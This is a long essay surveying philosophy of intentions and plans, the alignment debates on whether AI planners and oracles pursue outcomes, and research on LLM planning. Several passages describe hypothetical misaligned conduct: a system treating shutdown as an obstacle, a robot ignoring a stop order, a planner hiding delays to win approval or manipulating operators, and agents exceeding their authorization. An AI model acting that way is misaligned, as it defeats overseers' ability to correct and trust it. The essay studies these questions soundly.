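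It isn't obvious whether the regret test conflicts with consequentialism about choice. If future regret counts as a consequence, the courier at the café can weigh an hour with her friends against an evening of feeling bad, and driving past may be the better choice even at that point. Hammond later recast his theory in terms of avoiding consequences that an agent can predict she will regret. But Bratman's agent isn't trying to avoid an unpleasant feeling. She could do that with a pill that removed regret, and taking the pill would give her no reason to stop at the café.

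### Judging habits by their results

Bratman's 1992 article concerns a more ordinary situation, in which something has changed since a person made his plan and the question is whether he should reconsider it. For example, he has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert, but when he arrives, the tickets cost more than he expected.

Bratman normally leaves the question of whether to reconsider a plan to habit, and he judges the habit by its long-term results. He calls this a two-tier consequentialist view, because consequences justify the habit, which in turn justifies leaving the plan alone on a particular occasion. Besides saving thought, the habit makes people easier to plan with. If you know that I rarely reopen a decision to meet for lunch, you will be more willing to make plans with me. The habit also supports long projects, since someone who knows she won't use every difficulty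 as an excuse to abandon a book can justify the sacrifices of the first months.

This places Bratman between two other views of intentions. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable. On his view, a person has no reason to act on an intention once her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Other philosophers take an intention to be a commitment that has authority just because of what intentions are. Bratman suspects that this second view would let someone create a reason to do something foolish merely by deciding to do it.

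A two-tier view faces an old objection to rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. J. J. C. Smart considered a promise made to a dying man on a desert island. Suppose that breaking it would do more good than keeping it, although keeping promises is a good rule. If the only argument for the rule is that it does good, Smart saw no sense in following it here, and he called doing so "superstitious rule-worship". Similarly, someone who values a habit for its results seems to have no reason to follow it when she can see that it will make things worse.

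Bratman restricts his theory to cases where a habit settles whether a person reconsiders her plan. Once it is obvious to her that changing the plan would be worth the trouble, she must reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment, as she might late at night after several drinks. Bratman could have answered that any good habit contains an exception for obvious cases, but he can't be sure that such a habit always brings the best results. A person who could drink the toxin without reconsidering, for example, would be a million dollars richer.

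McClennen argued that Bratman's reasoning leads further than Bratman takes it. If the benefits of coordination count in favor of a habit, then so do the benefits of coordinating with one's future self, which in the toxin case come to a million dollars. Bratman agrees about the benefits but keeps the restriction, because he is writing about reflective people, who want to justify both their rules and their actions. Without it, such a person would have to think that her habit is good because of its consequences, and also that she should follow it now despite an overwhelming argument from consequences against doing so.

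The restriction gives up gains that are available only to someone who won't reconsider, and it relies on a case being "obvious", which is a matter of degree. If a person suspects that she would do better to change her plan but isn't certain, it is unclear whether she may keep to it out of habit or is obliged to think again.

### Designing a planner that can't think better of it

Bratman conjectured that the restriction is unnecessary for someone designing an artificial planner with limited computing power. The designer can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans has the best results overall.

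Suppose a delivery robot takes reservations at $10 each. If it always keeps them, customers will reserve it on 100 days out of 100, and it will earn $1,000. If it drops a reservation whenever a $30 job comes up, customers will trust it less and reserve it on only 60 days. On five of those days it will take the better job, so it will earn 55 × $10 + 5 × $30 = $700. A designer who cares about earnings will therefore make the robot keep every reservation, even though on some days it will turn down $30 to earn $10. The designer justifies the rule by its results and the robot only follows it, so neither has to accept the rule because of its results and then refuse to break it when that would bring better results.

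The argument seems to depend much more on how reflective the system is than on whether it is artificial. A robot that could ask why it keeps its reservations and work out the answer would be in the same position as Bratman's reflective person. People can't examine every habit they rely on, because examining a habit takes time and draws on other habits.

Laura DeHelian and McClennen replied to Bratman along these lines. They denied that McClennen's book had defended the unrestricted two-tier view. They claimed that the book's approach makes Smart's problem smaller, as Bratman's restriction does, and that nothing in Bratman's account of plans prevents him from adopting it. The approach also doesn't require different standards for people and machines.

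Resolute choice looks less like rule-worship if it has only one tier. The resolute person judges this particular plan, including its unpleasant last step, against the other plans she could have carried out, rather than obeying a general rule that happens to give the wrong result today. The best plan includes drinking the toxin. But in the afternoon she can still see that she would be better off not drinking it, so she needs a reason to give her judgment of the whole plan priority over her judgment of what remains of it. Hammond's principle rules out that priority, and McClennen's argument from the gains to her earlier and later selves is meant to justify it.

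### Acting from within a practice

Hammond, McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman (in 1992) all judge something by its results. The writer Peli Grietzer rejects this approach. His essay on how AI systems ought to reason, *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, begins by claiming that rational people have practices, such as mathematics, friendship or craft, rather than goals. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that sustain and develop one another. A person in a practice tries to "promote x x-ingly", for example to promote mathematics by doing good mathematics.

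The example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which good work builds on earlier good work and tends to lead to more of it. Grietzer infers that there is no point in asking whether a fine proof is valuable in itself or as a means to later proofs, because being fruitful is part of what makes it fine. Laitinen (2015), in *Practices as 'Actual' Sources of Goodness of Actions*, discusses a related example from the philosopher Michael Thompson, in which someone does a thing for another person just because she promised to. The goodness of her act comes from the practice of promising, so she can answer Smart's desert island case without mentioning results.

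Practices of this kind are possible only if acting excellently is also effective. For example, the most excellent thing a mathematician can do as a mathematician must also be roughly the best way to bring about more excellent mathematics. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and admits that it can fail in odd cases. If a billionaire offered to give $100 billion to mathematics research if a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than proving any theorem.

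His earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, gives a formula for how such an agent values an action a:

V(a) = u(how x-like a is) + v(how x-like the agent's later actions will be, on average, if it does a).

Both u and v have upper limits, and v's is lower. Suppose x is honesty, u can reach 10, and v can reach 3. A courier has dropped a parcel and is deciding what to do.

| Option | Honesty of the act | Expected later honesty | Total |
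|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer today | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Tell the customer tomorrow, after a meeting that makes it easier to report accidents | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Forge evidence that gets a dishonest manager dismissed | 2 | 3 | 5 |

She will act slightly less honestly now for the sake of more honesty later, but she would not forge evidence, however much later honesty resulted. Someone who aimed only to maximize later honesty would forge evidence if that led to the most honesty later.

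Outcomes still matter in the formula, since its second term concerns only them. Grietzer concedes in his notes that one can describe any such agent as maximizing some utility function, though an unnatural one. He therefore uses "consequentialist" in a narrower sense, for an agent that can evaluate outcomes separately from the means and usually chooses on the basis of outcomes. The courier in the table isn't a consequentialist in that sense. She also differs from Hammond's agent. If good work has to build on what came before, two mathematicians with the same options today may have reason to choose differently because of what each has already done, unless their histories count among the consequences.

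Practices still contain means and ends, however. A mathematician proves a lemma because her theorem needs it, and takes a bus because her office is across town. Grietzer worries about where to draw the line, asking whether buying amphetamines would count as doing mathematics, or whether using up the Earth to get more computing power would count for an AI mathematician. He answers that separate support practices should supply what mathematics needs, and that kindness, honesty and similar virtues should govern all practices. But supplying what another activity needs is still a means to that activity, whatever virtues govern the supplying. A practice can determine what a person aims at and which means she will consider, but she still has to find steps that make later steps possible.

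One can also accept much of what Grietzer says about mathematics without giving up goals. In *Rational Powers in Action*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that instrumental reasoning is mainly about pursuing long-term ends that are partly open. Someone who sets out to write a book doesn't know exactly what would count as having written it, and no single choice will produce it, but she still has an end and looks for means to it. A mathematician who wants to advance her field may be in a similar position.

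"Promote x x-ingly" is not circular as long as the agent already has some way to rate how honest or how mathematical an action is, although a reader of the earlier essay objected that it was. Much then depends on that rating. Gossip leads to more gossip too, and the people best at it do the most to spread it. Grietzer allows that his conditions are necessary and not sufficient, so a person who wants to know whether a practice deserves her effort needs some further standard.

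## Is it the plan or the planner that aims at an outcome?

A travel agent can plan a client's trip to Lisbon without caring whether the client ever goes. Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether powerful AI systems would be safer if they, similarly, only wrote plans and people carried them out. Would such systems be aiming at the outcomes of their plans?

The answer depends partly on what "aiming" means, and people in this debate often use the word differently. It can mean that a plan leads to an outcome, that a process selects the plan because it leads to that outcome, or that an agent keeps working toward the outcome when the plan fails.

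### A system that only writes plans

Yudkowsky argued about this with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, in online conversations that Soares moderated in September 2021. Ngo thought people would plausibly build AI systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky doubted that this would happen by default. He tailored his replies to Ngo's questions and has asked readers not to treat any of them as his main argument.

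In one example, Ngo observed that a cat's visual cortex, which processes sight, recognizes patterns and doesn't seem to search for good results. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the whole cat finds movements that end with a caught mouse, in varying surroundings. The cat may never compare plans. When it misses a mouse, small adjustments may occur all over its brain, and later it acts on the adjusted patterns. These patterns work together because past successes and failures shaped them.

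Yudkowsky made a similar point when Ngo asked whether writing a poem a few words at a time counts as planning. He said that planning is one way to succeed at a search, and that the danger comes from the strength of the search, however it works. He suggested imagining a broken time machine that has no mind but always produces whichever outputs will in fact lead to more paper clips. If harming its builders would lead to more paper clips, the machine's outputs would reflect that fact about the world.

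Ngo then asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans, and why it should matter that people stood between the system and the machines that act on its output. If the system designed something for a laboratory to make, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having someone retype the design into an email.

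Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't choose plans without aiming at consequences, if the visual cortex can recognize objects without aiming at them. He guessed Yudkowsky would answer that a planner trained on people's feedback about its plans may learn to produce plans that get good feedback, even when they aren't good plans.

Suppose a program suggests routes to a dispatcher, who has to approve them.

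| Route | Driving time | Chance that the dispatcher approves |
|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 30 minutes | 60% |
| Main road | 40 minutes | 90% |

A program that scores routes by driving time picks the back streets, while one that has learned to get approval picks the slower main road and would get even more approval if it could hide the delay.

Yudkowsky replied that selecting plans for approval is still selecting them for a consequence. He said the problem remains even if developers avoid this and get exactly the planner they asked for, because it will still produce plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He therefore compared asking for a planning system that isn't consequentialist to asking for "nonwet water". He said the work itself is consequentialist, whatever does it, and that someone whose plans favored no outcome over any other might as well lie on the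 ground twitching at random.

This is right about what makes a plan useful, since directions to an address are good only if they lead there. But it doesn't follow that the program will do anything more to get the parcel delivered. If the program scores directions only by driving time, it won't score higher by reprinting them in larger type after the dispatcher throws them away. A program that scored its outputs by actual deliveries might reprint them.

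### Planning for a situation that isn't real

Ngo made a related distinction between an agent trying to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in and a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. The system returns a plan even if nobody is in that situation.

Yudkowsky granted that such a planner was a coherent design and might be noticeably less dangerous, because it wouldn't be optimizing the actual world. But he replied that training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, but it didn't produce humans whose only explicit aim is to leave more descendants. Training on imaginary situations could similarly produce a system that cares about more than imaginary situations. A plan that would harm its users in an imaginary situation might also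 harm them in the real one. Someone could also give the planner a description of the actual world, which would make it dangerous without any change to its internal workings.

Soares added that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan that would work and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is one, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from acting, because a short command could pass its plans to something that executes them.

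Later developments support him on this point. The loop that turns a language model into an agent can be a simple program, although developers also train models to work well inside it. But people decide whether to add the loop, so how readily a planner becomes an agent depends partly on who has access to it and what they want from it.

Ngo also asked whether training could make a planner favor the task, so that it spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that the system wouldn't divide its work this way, since both kinds of thought would just be ways of getting results. He added that even 1% would be lethal if the system ever finished a thought about how to harm its operators.

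Ngo suggested that a system limited to short, high-level plans might have less room to manipulate people. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world. Its plan is short and safe, but useless because no work went into it. If people could follow a short plan but couldn't have found it themselves, finding it must have taken difficult reasoning about the world, and that reasoning could be disastrous if it aimed at the wrong outcome.

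Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2021, when Shah was summarizing the debate for an alignment newsletter. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky called a system that states plans without executing them a possible but small improvement. Yudkowsky objected that it would be no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, and that if they were too weak for that, the system might be safe, but only in the way that a rock is. If the extra safety shrinks as the plans become more powerful, this objection is consistent with what he had granted in September.

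Shah was more optimistic. He argued that a stated plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads. Having people carry out the plans therefore raises the level of intelligence at which a system becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough for people to do something useful with the system first. This depends largely on whether people can check the plans. A dispatcher can compare a courier's directions with a map, but nobody could check megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms.

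### The search for powerful plans

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalized account of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Raemon reports a related argument by Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values. Specifying those values takes a lot of information, so a plan picked only because it works is unlikely to respect them all.

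This argument does not require an agent that acts. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, would also have to find its plan somewhere on the list. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people who expect an oracle to be safe wrongly attribute the problem to the system that makes decisions.

Asking the oracle for a hundred plans and picking a reasonable one works well if half of all workable plans are acceptable. But if only one in a million is acceptable, and the oracle draws workable plans at random, the chance that the hundred include an acceptable one is about one in ten thousand.

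Checking the plans may not be enough either. Suppose a reviewer passes every acceptable plan and rejects 99% of the others. If half the plans are acceptable, about 99% of the plans that pass will be acceptable. But if only one in a million is acceptable, about ten thousand unacceptable plans will pass for every acceptable one.

These figures depend on the assumption that the system is equally likely to choose any workable plan, but real planners favor some plans over others. A navigation program considers only routes along roads, and a language model trained on human writing tends to suggest the sort of thing people write. Wentworth's argument therefore also depends on the claim that no familiar plan works when the task is hard enough. Raemon isn't sure that training an oracle to give reasonable-seeming plans would help, because the oracle might then give harmful plans that seem reasonable.

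Ngo replied to Raemon by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, and he guessed that it also fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. He was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. That leaves open whether it works for tasks such as founding a billion-dollar company or curing cancer. Since the argument has the same structure for every task, it can't by itself show where the danger begins.

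Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is connected to the rest of the world. Chess programs search through the consequences of their actions but consider only legal moves. In an example from a further comment, an oracle can use any means to help someone beat a grandmaster. It tells the player to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose. In both cases the goal is to win at chess, but the oracle can choose from a much wider range of actions.

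Ngo was asking what the *first* system able to do an important task would be like. Human brains evolved under much more pressure to compete with other people than to do science, so a machine might surpass people at science while remaining relatively poor at gaining power. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of argument that it is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones after a few changes. He thought that scientific ability and the ability to gain power also had more in common than Ngo supposed.

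He made a partial exception for proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, and the search for one doesn't need a model of the world, so he thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that didn't pursue goals outside mathematics. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would protect the world from dangerous AI.

### Better planning as a subgoal

Alignment researchers call staying in existence, acquiring resources and learning more "convergent instrumental goals", because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to include them in their plans. Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo claim that these are all cases of a single goal of bringing about more or better planners for whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Their slogan is "Plan to P2B Better", in which P2B stands for the slogan itself.

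A courier who can't complete her delivery right now can still put her later self in a better position by filling the tank, charging her phone or calling the bridge office. Kumar and Kokotajlo call this "passing the buck". Even glancing up from a phone while walking through a building counts, because a moment later the walker knows where the door handle is.

One commenter thought this claim was strained when applied to resources. A full tank lets the courier drive farther, and one could equally say that planning serves the use of resources. Kumar and Kokotajlo count a planner as better if it is closer to the goal or can approach it faster, so a full tank makes the courier a better planner by definition. They accept that this makes their claim close to trivial, but defend it as a useful way of looking at agency.

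An agent that only improved its plans would never achieve anything. One reply is that better planning is only a means, and that an agent should act directly whenever it can see how. But those who give this reply also expect some agents to end up pursuing such means, including acquiring money, for their own sake.

These steps can appear in a plan even if the system that wrote it has no future self to help. A route program that scores one set of directions and then stops may still give directions that begin with "fill the tank and call the bridge office", because such directions are more likely to lead to a delivery. A more ambitious plan might include acquiring money or influence. The people who followed the plan would do the acquiring, and they might not see its purpose.

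### Success at long tasks and "wanting"

In 2023, Soares argued that the ability to do long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting things. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had expected goal-directed agents would change their minds. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

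He uses "wanting" in a behavioral sense that implies nothing about feelings or internal mechanisms. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it got rid of the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because it wins however its opponent moves.

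Soares argues that obstacles keep disrupting long plans. A system that drifted toward a new target at each obstacle would seldom reach the original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. He regards this as a matter of degree and close to a tautology.

The nine-press plan for the dial in the closed box shows why obstacles must be part of the definition. The plan works from every starting position, but it doesn't correct for later changes. If someone moved the dial to 1 just before the last press, the dial would stay at 1. A person who could see the dial and wanted it at 0 would keep pressing. Wanting in Soares's sense therefore requires responding to circumstances, as well as keeping the same end while the means change.

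Soares also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that the target a system keeps returning to may not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Early humans wanted good meals and the admiration of friends, and in their environment, pursuing these led them to have descendants. The later use of birth control showed that leaving descendants had never been their aim. If a very capable system had acquired the wrong target, he argues, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

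### Changing the target

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares had conflated two ideas. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it can suggest methods and adapt them to obstacles, and it does the same for Y if asked about Y instead. People can control what such a system "wants" by changing the prompt. But arguments that AI is dangerous rely on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and success at long tasks doesn't show that they are unable to.

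Suppose two delivery robots are equally good at getting round obstacles. One heads for whatever destination it was last given, and the other has a fixed destination of its own, which happens to match its first order.

| Event | Robot with a changeable target | Robot with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge is closed | Finds another route | Finds another route |
| The dispatcher sends a new address | Goes to the new address | Keeps going to the old one |
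| The dispatcher tells it to stop | Stops | Keeps going |

The dispatcher cannot tell from the closed bridge which robot she has. Both robots want, in Soares's sense, to reach the first address, and they would do equally well in a test that counted only completed deliveries.

Kokotajlo answered that Soares had claimed only that success at long tasks goes with wanting, not with hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Kokotajlo thought that wanting is a matter of degree, that language models with suitable prompts and an outer loop already want things to some extent, and that later systems will want them more. He treated whether people can see and change what a system wants as a separate question, and thought the outlook is good if they can keep doing so even with very capable systems. At the time, people could read much of an agent's reasoning in the text it wrote before acting, and he was working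 on what happens when that text no longer accurately reflects the reasoning.

Separating the two questions makes Soares's claim easier to defend but less alarming, because the claim then supports the conclusion about shutdown only if someone also shows that the target resists change. Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thought that a system that earns high reward in training across many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that has regularly accompanied reward.

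Others in the discussion suggested ways to complete long projects without giving any one system a long-term target. In one proposal, a person reviews each hour's work on a six-month project and rates how useful it seems. The system might learn only to produce work that the reviewer rates highly, while people make sure that the hours of work together advance the project. The commenter who proposed this accepted that it might reduce performance considerably.

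Another commenter distinguished the model from the agent built around it. Someone who examined only the model's inputs and outputs might find no lasting target, because the model only responds to each input. The whole agent could still keep returning to the same target for days, because the loop keeps prompting the model for the next step toward it. In that case, the target is in the instructions and the loop, where people can read it.

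### Planning tasks and design tasks

Soares's argument seems strongest for tasks in which the world responds, such as running a company. A later commenter accepted it for such tasks but doubted that it applied to design. A system might produce a complete rocket design from a specification in one go, much as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find out what their specification had left out, and ask again, so the people would be the ones making repeated corrections to reach the goal.

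According to this commenter, the Yudkowsky of the 2021 conversations would have replied that good engineering involves trying an idea, seeing how it fails and trying another. On this view, a failed calculation is an obstacle like a closed bridge, so someone designing a rocket is planning around obstacles even at a desk. The commenter thought this reply was becoming less plausible, because a large enough network might do directly what people can only do by trial and error.

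Even a design produced in one go is the result of outcome-directed search if the system selects it because it would meet the specification. But a system that stops after delivering the design doesn't want a working rocket in Soares's sense, because it does nothing if the rocket fails. Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations is similar. Yudkowsky's replies concern how a system selects a plan, while Soares's claim is mostly about what a system does when a plan goes wrong, so one can accept either without accepting the other.

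Some long tasks may also need little wanting because one worker can hand them to another. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of Alice, whose employer replaces her partway through a project with Bob, who is capable but new to it. If Bob can carry on after a brief talk and a look at her notes, each step requires only what is in the notes. The commenter expected AI systems to learn to do such tasks, and thought that success at them would show little about agency.

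### What has happened since

AI agents have become much better at long tasks since 2021. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks don't reliably measure longer times.

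If Soares is right, wanting in the behavioral sense should have grown too. It probably has, since an agent can rarely finish a day's work without getting around some obstacles. But Christiano never denied that systems would get better at getting around obstacles when prompted, so the figures don't show which of them is right. METR's measure, like the test that both delivery robots pass, counts completed tasks.

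The figures are more relevant to a suggestion Ngo made in 2021. He imagined an agent that could run scientific experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky replied that limiting a system's attention was one of several tactics that might reduce the danger, though he didn't think they would make the system safe, even together. He noted that a model trained on passages of about 380 tokens could handle about 4,000. Horizons have since grown so quickly that a short one seems to offer only temporary protection, unless developers choose to keep it short.

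Some of the disagreement was hard to test from the start. In reply to Soares, one critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The critic was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, but didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way the other side would accept. Another commenter replied that defining the term was almost the whole disagreement.

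Ngo had a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's use of "consequentialism", in remarks quoted at the start of the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. He couldn't tell whether the idea was definite enough to predict anything, so he asked for impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that probability theory, for example, is a different kind of idea from Newton's theory of gravity and should be held to a different standard. He thought people should ask how anyone knows that real systems come close to the abstraction. The distinction is fair, but he still needs evidence about the systems that people actually build.

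In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their authorization. These cases show that instructions don't reliably limit what an agent does, so someone who can change an agent's prompt doesn't necessarily control the agent. They are weaker evidence that the agents had lasting targets of their own, because an agent can also overstep its limits by trying too hard to complete its assigned task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the task and see whether the overstepping changed with it.

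## Do today's AI systems act on plans?

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can produce valid plans, whether they carry out the plans they state, and whether they plan internally without stating a plan. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Producing valid plans

In 2023, language models failed at easy planning problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) gave them problems with toy blocks and disguised some by changing names, such as "pick up" to "attack". The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the preconditions and effects of each action. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems in ordinary English. The researchers attributed any success the models had to pattern matching, because changing names should not affect reasoning.

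Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reached a different conclusion about recent models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps, whereas PlanBench, an earlier benchmark, used at most five blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also tested a disguised version in which random strings replaced all the names. The next table shows how many problems each system solved. The first two systems are classical planners, and Scorpion Maidu was the strongest one in the comparison.

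| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Scorpion Maidu by only 11 problems, a difference that chance could explain. In the transport domain, Gemini solved four more problems with random names than with ordinary ones. Its results also varied by domain. It solved all 45 problems in which a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But it solved only 16 of the problems in which planetary rovers gather samples, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

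Researchers still disagree about how the models solve these problems. According to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the fact that models perform worse when names are disguised confirms that they use their knowledge of the world and do not search symbolically. That reading fits GPT-5, which solved a quarter fewer problems with disguised names, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 6% fewer.

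A model could also overcome the disguise by recognizing the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often did so in four of the eight domains. It recognized Sokoban, for example, from the grid with boxes to push. But its total fell by seven both in the domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and in those it never recognized (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained why its total fell so little, the total should have fallen more in the domains it never recognized.

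The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of expensive chips. A language model's plan also isn't guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to check it. These are classical problems, in which nothing unexpected happens. A model that solves them can write a long fixed plan (GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator), but it may be much worse at carrying out a plan or changing it.

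Planning may also involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some concern single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or what must happen in every successful plan. For a courier, whether she can cross the north bridge now is a question of the first kind, and whether every route to the customer crosses the river is a question of the second.

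The researchers compared statistical models of the answers. The one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the second term is 0.2, the model can't answer correctly more than 20% of the time, however good it is at single steps. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step did better on questions about single steps, but hardly better on questions about what is reachable. Letting a model keep files of explored situations and dead ends usually didn't help either.

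The evidence for two abilities is only suggestive. The preferred statistical model correctly predicted 86.1% of the held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a model with a single ability. The largest language model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone making a plan also needs only one route that works, and can find it without being able to list everything that is impossible.

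### Carrying out a stated plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three set-ups. In the first, an agent acts one step at a time without stating a plan. In the second, it chooses a planning method and writes a plan, then acts in the same step-by-step loop with the plan in its prompt. In the third, a program runs the agent's chosen method, so the agent can't depart from it.

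The agent could choose among four methods:

- follow a list of steps without revising it;
- revise the remaining steps after each one;
- divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers;
- carry out several plans and let a judge pick the best result.

The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks (ALFWorld), faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) and two sets of website tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web). A checking program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. When agents had a plan in their prompt but no program enforcing it, they kept between 12% and 45% of their plans on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and Mind2Web, depending on the model. They generally did better on WebArena. The results for DeepSeek are below.

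| Tasks | Plans kept in the ordinary loop | Success with no stated plan | Success with a stated plan | Success when a program ran the agent's chosen method | Success when a program ran the best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
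| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Writing a plan made little difference by itself. Using a program to run the method helped a great deal on ALFWorld, but not simply because the agent kept to its plan. The best methods also divided up the work or made several attempts. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain, since trying several plans on ALFWorld still beat three runs of the ordinary loop with the same judge by 12 to 38 percentage points. The closest test of keeping to a plan is the method that follows a list without revising it. With DeepSeek, this method succeeded on 55.6% of ALFWorld tasks, about eight points more than the ordinary loop with a plan, but on only 37.2% of WebArena tasks, ten points less than that loop.

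Agents were much less likely to keep long plans. On ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, since each extra step is another chance to depart from the plan. This could explain DeepSeek's decline on Mind2Web, where it kept 39% of its plans with four or five steps and 31% of those with six or seven. If it had been equally likely to carry out each step, it would have kept about 26% of the longer plans. But the same calculation predicts that Gemma would keep 36% of its longer plans on ALFWorld, and it kept only 5%.

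All these percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with the program was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so it is often unclear whether an agent has kept its plan. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. If an agent plans to search three cupboards and finds the cup in the first, it has no reason to open the others, but the program would count that plan as broken.

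The agents did not match their methods well to particular tasks. Oota and colleagues randomly reassigned each agent's choices among its tasks 5,000 times and calculated how often it would then have succeeded. The real choices did not reliably outperform the shuffled ones. An agent's announcement that a task calls for subgoals therefore gives little information about the task. Showing the models examples of tasks paired with suitable methods usually helped, most of all on ALFWorld.

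### Plan or habit?

An agent's actions can match a plan that has no influence on them. One way to test for influence is to change the plan and see whether the actions change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Plan to Action* with SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and test the patch. They examined 21,120 runs by four models with eight versions of the instructions, including one with no plan.

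They scored each run from 0 to 1 by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root:

- the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out;
- the share that first occurred in the right order;
- the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together.

An agent that carries out all four phases but writes its test before looking at the code scores 1, 3/4 and 1, for an overall score of about 0.91. If it also runs the software's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention, the third number falls to 4/5 and the overall score to about 0.84.

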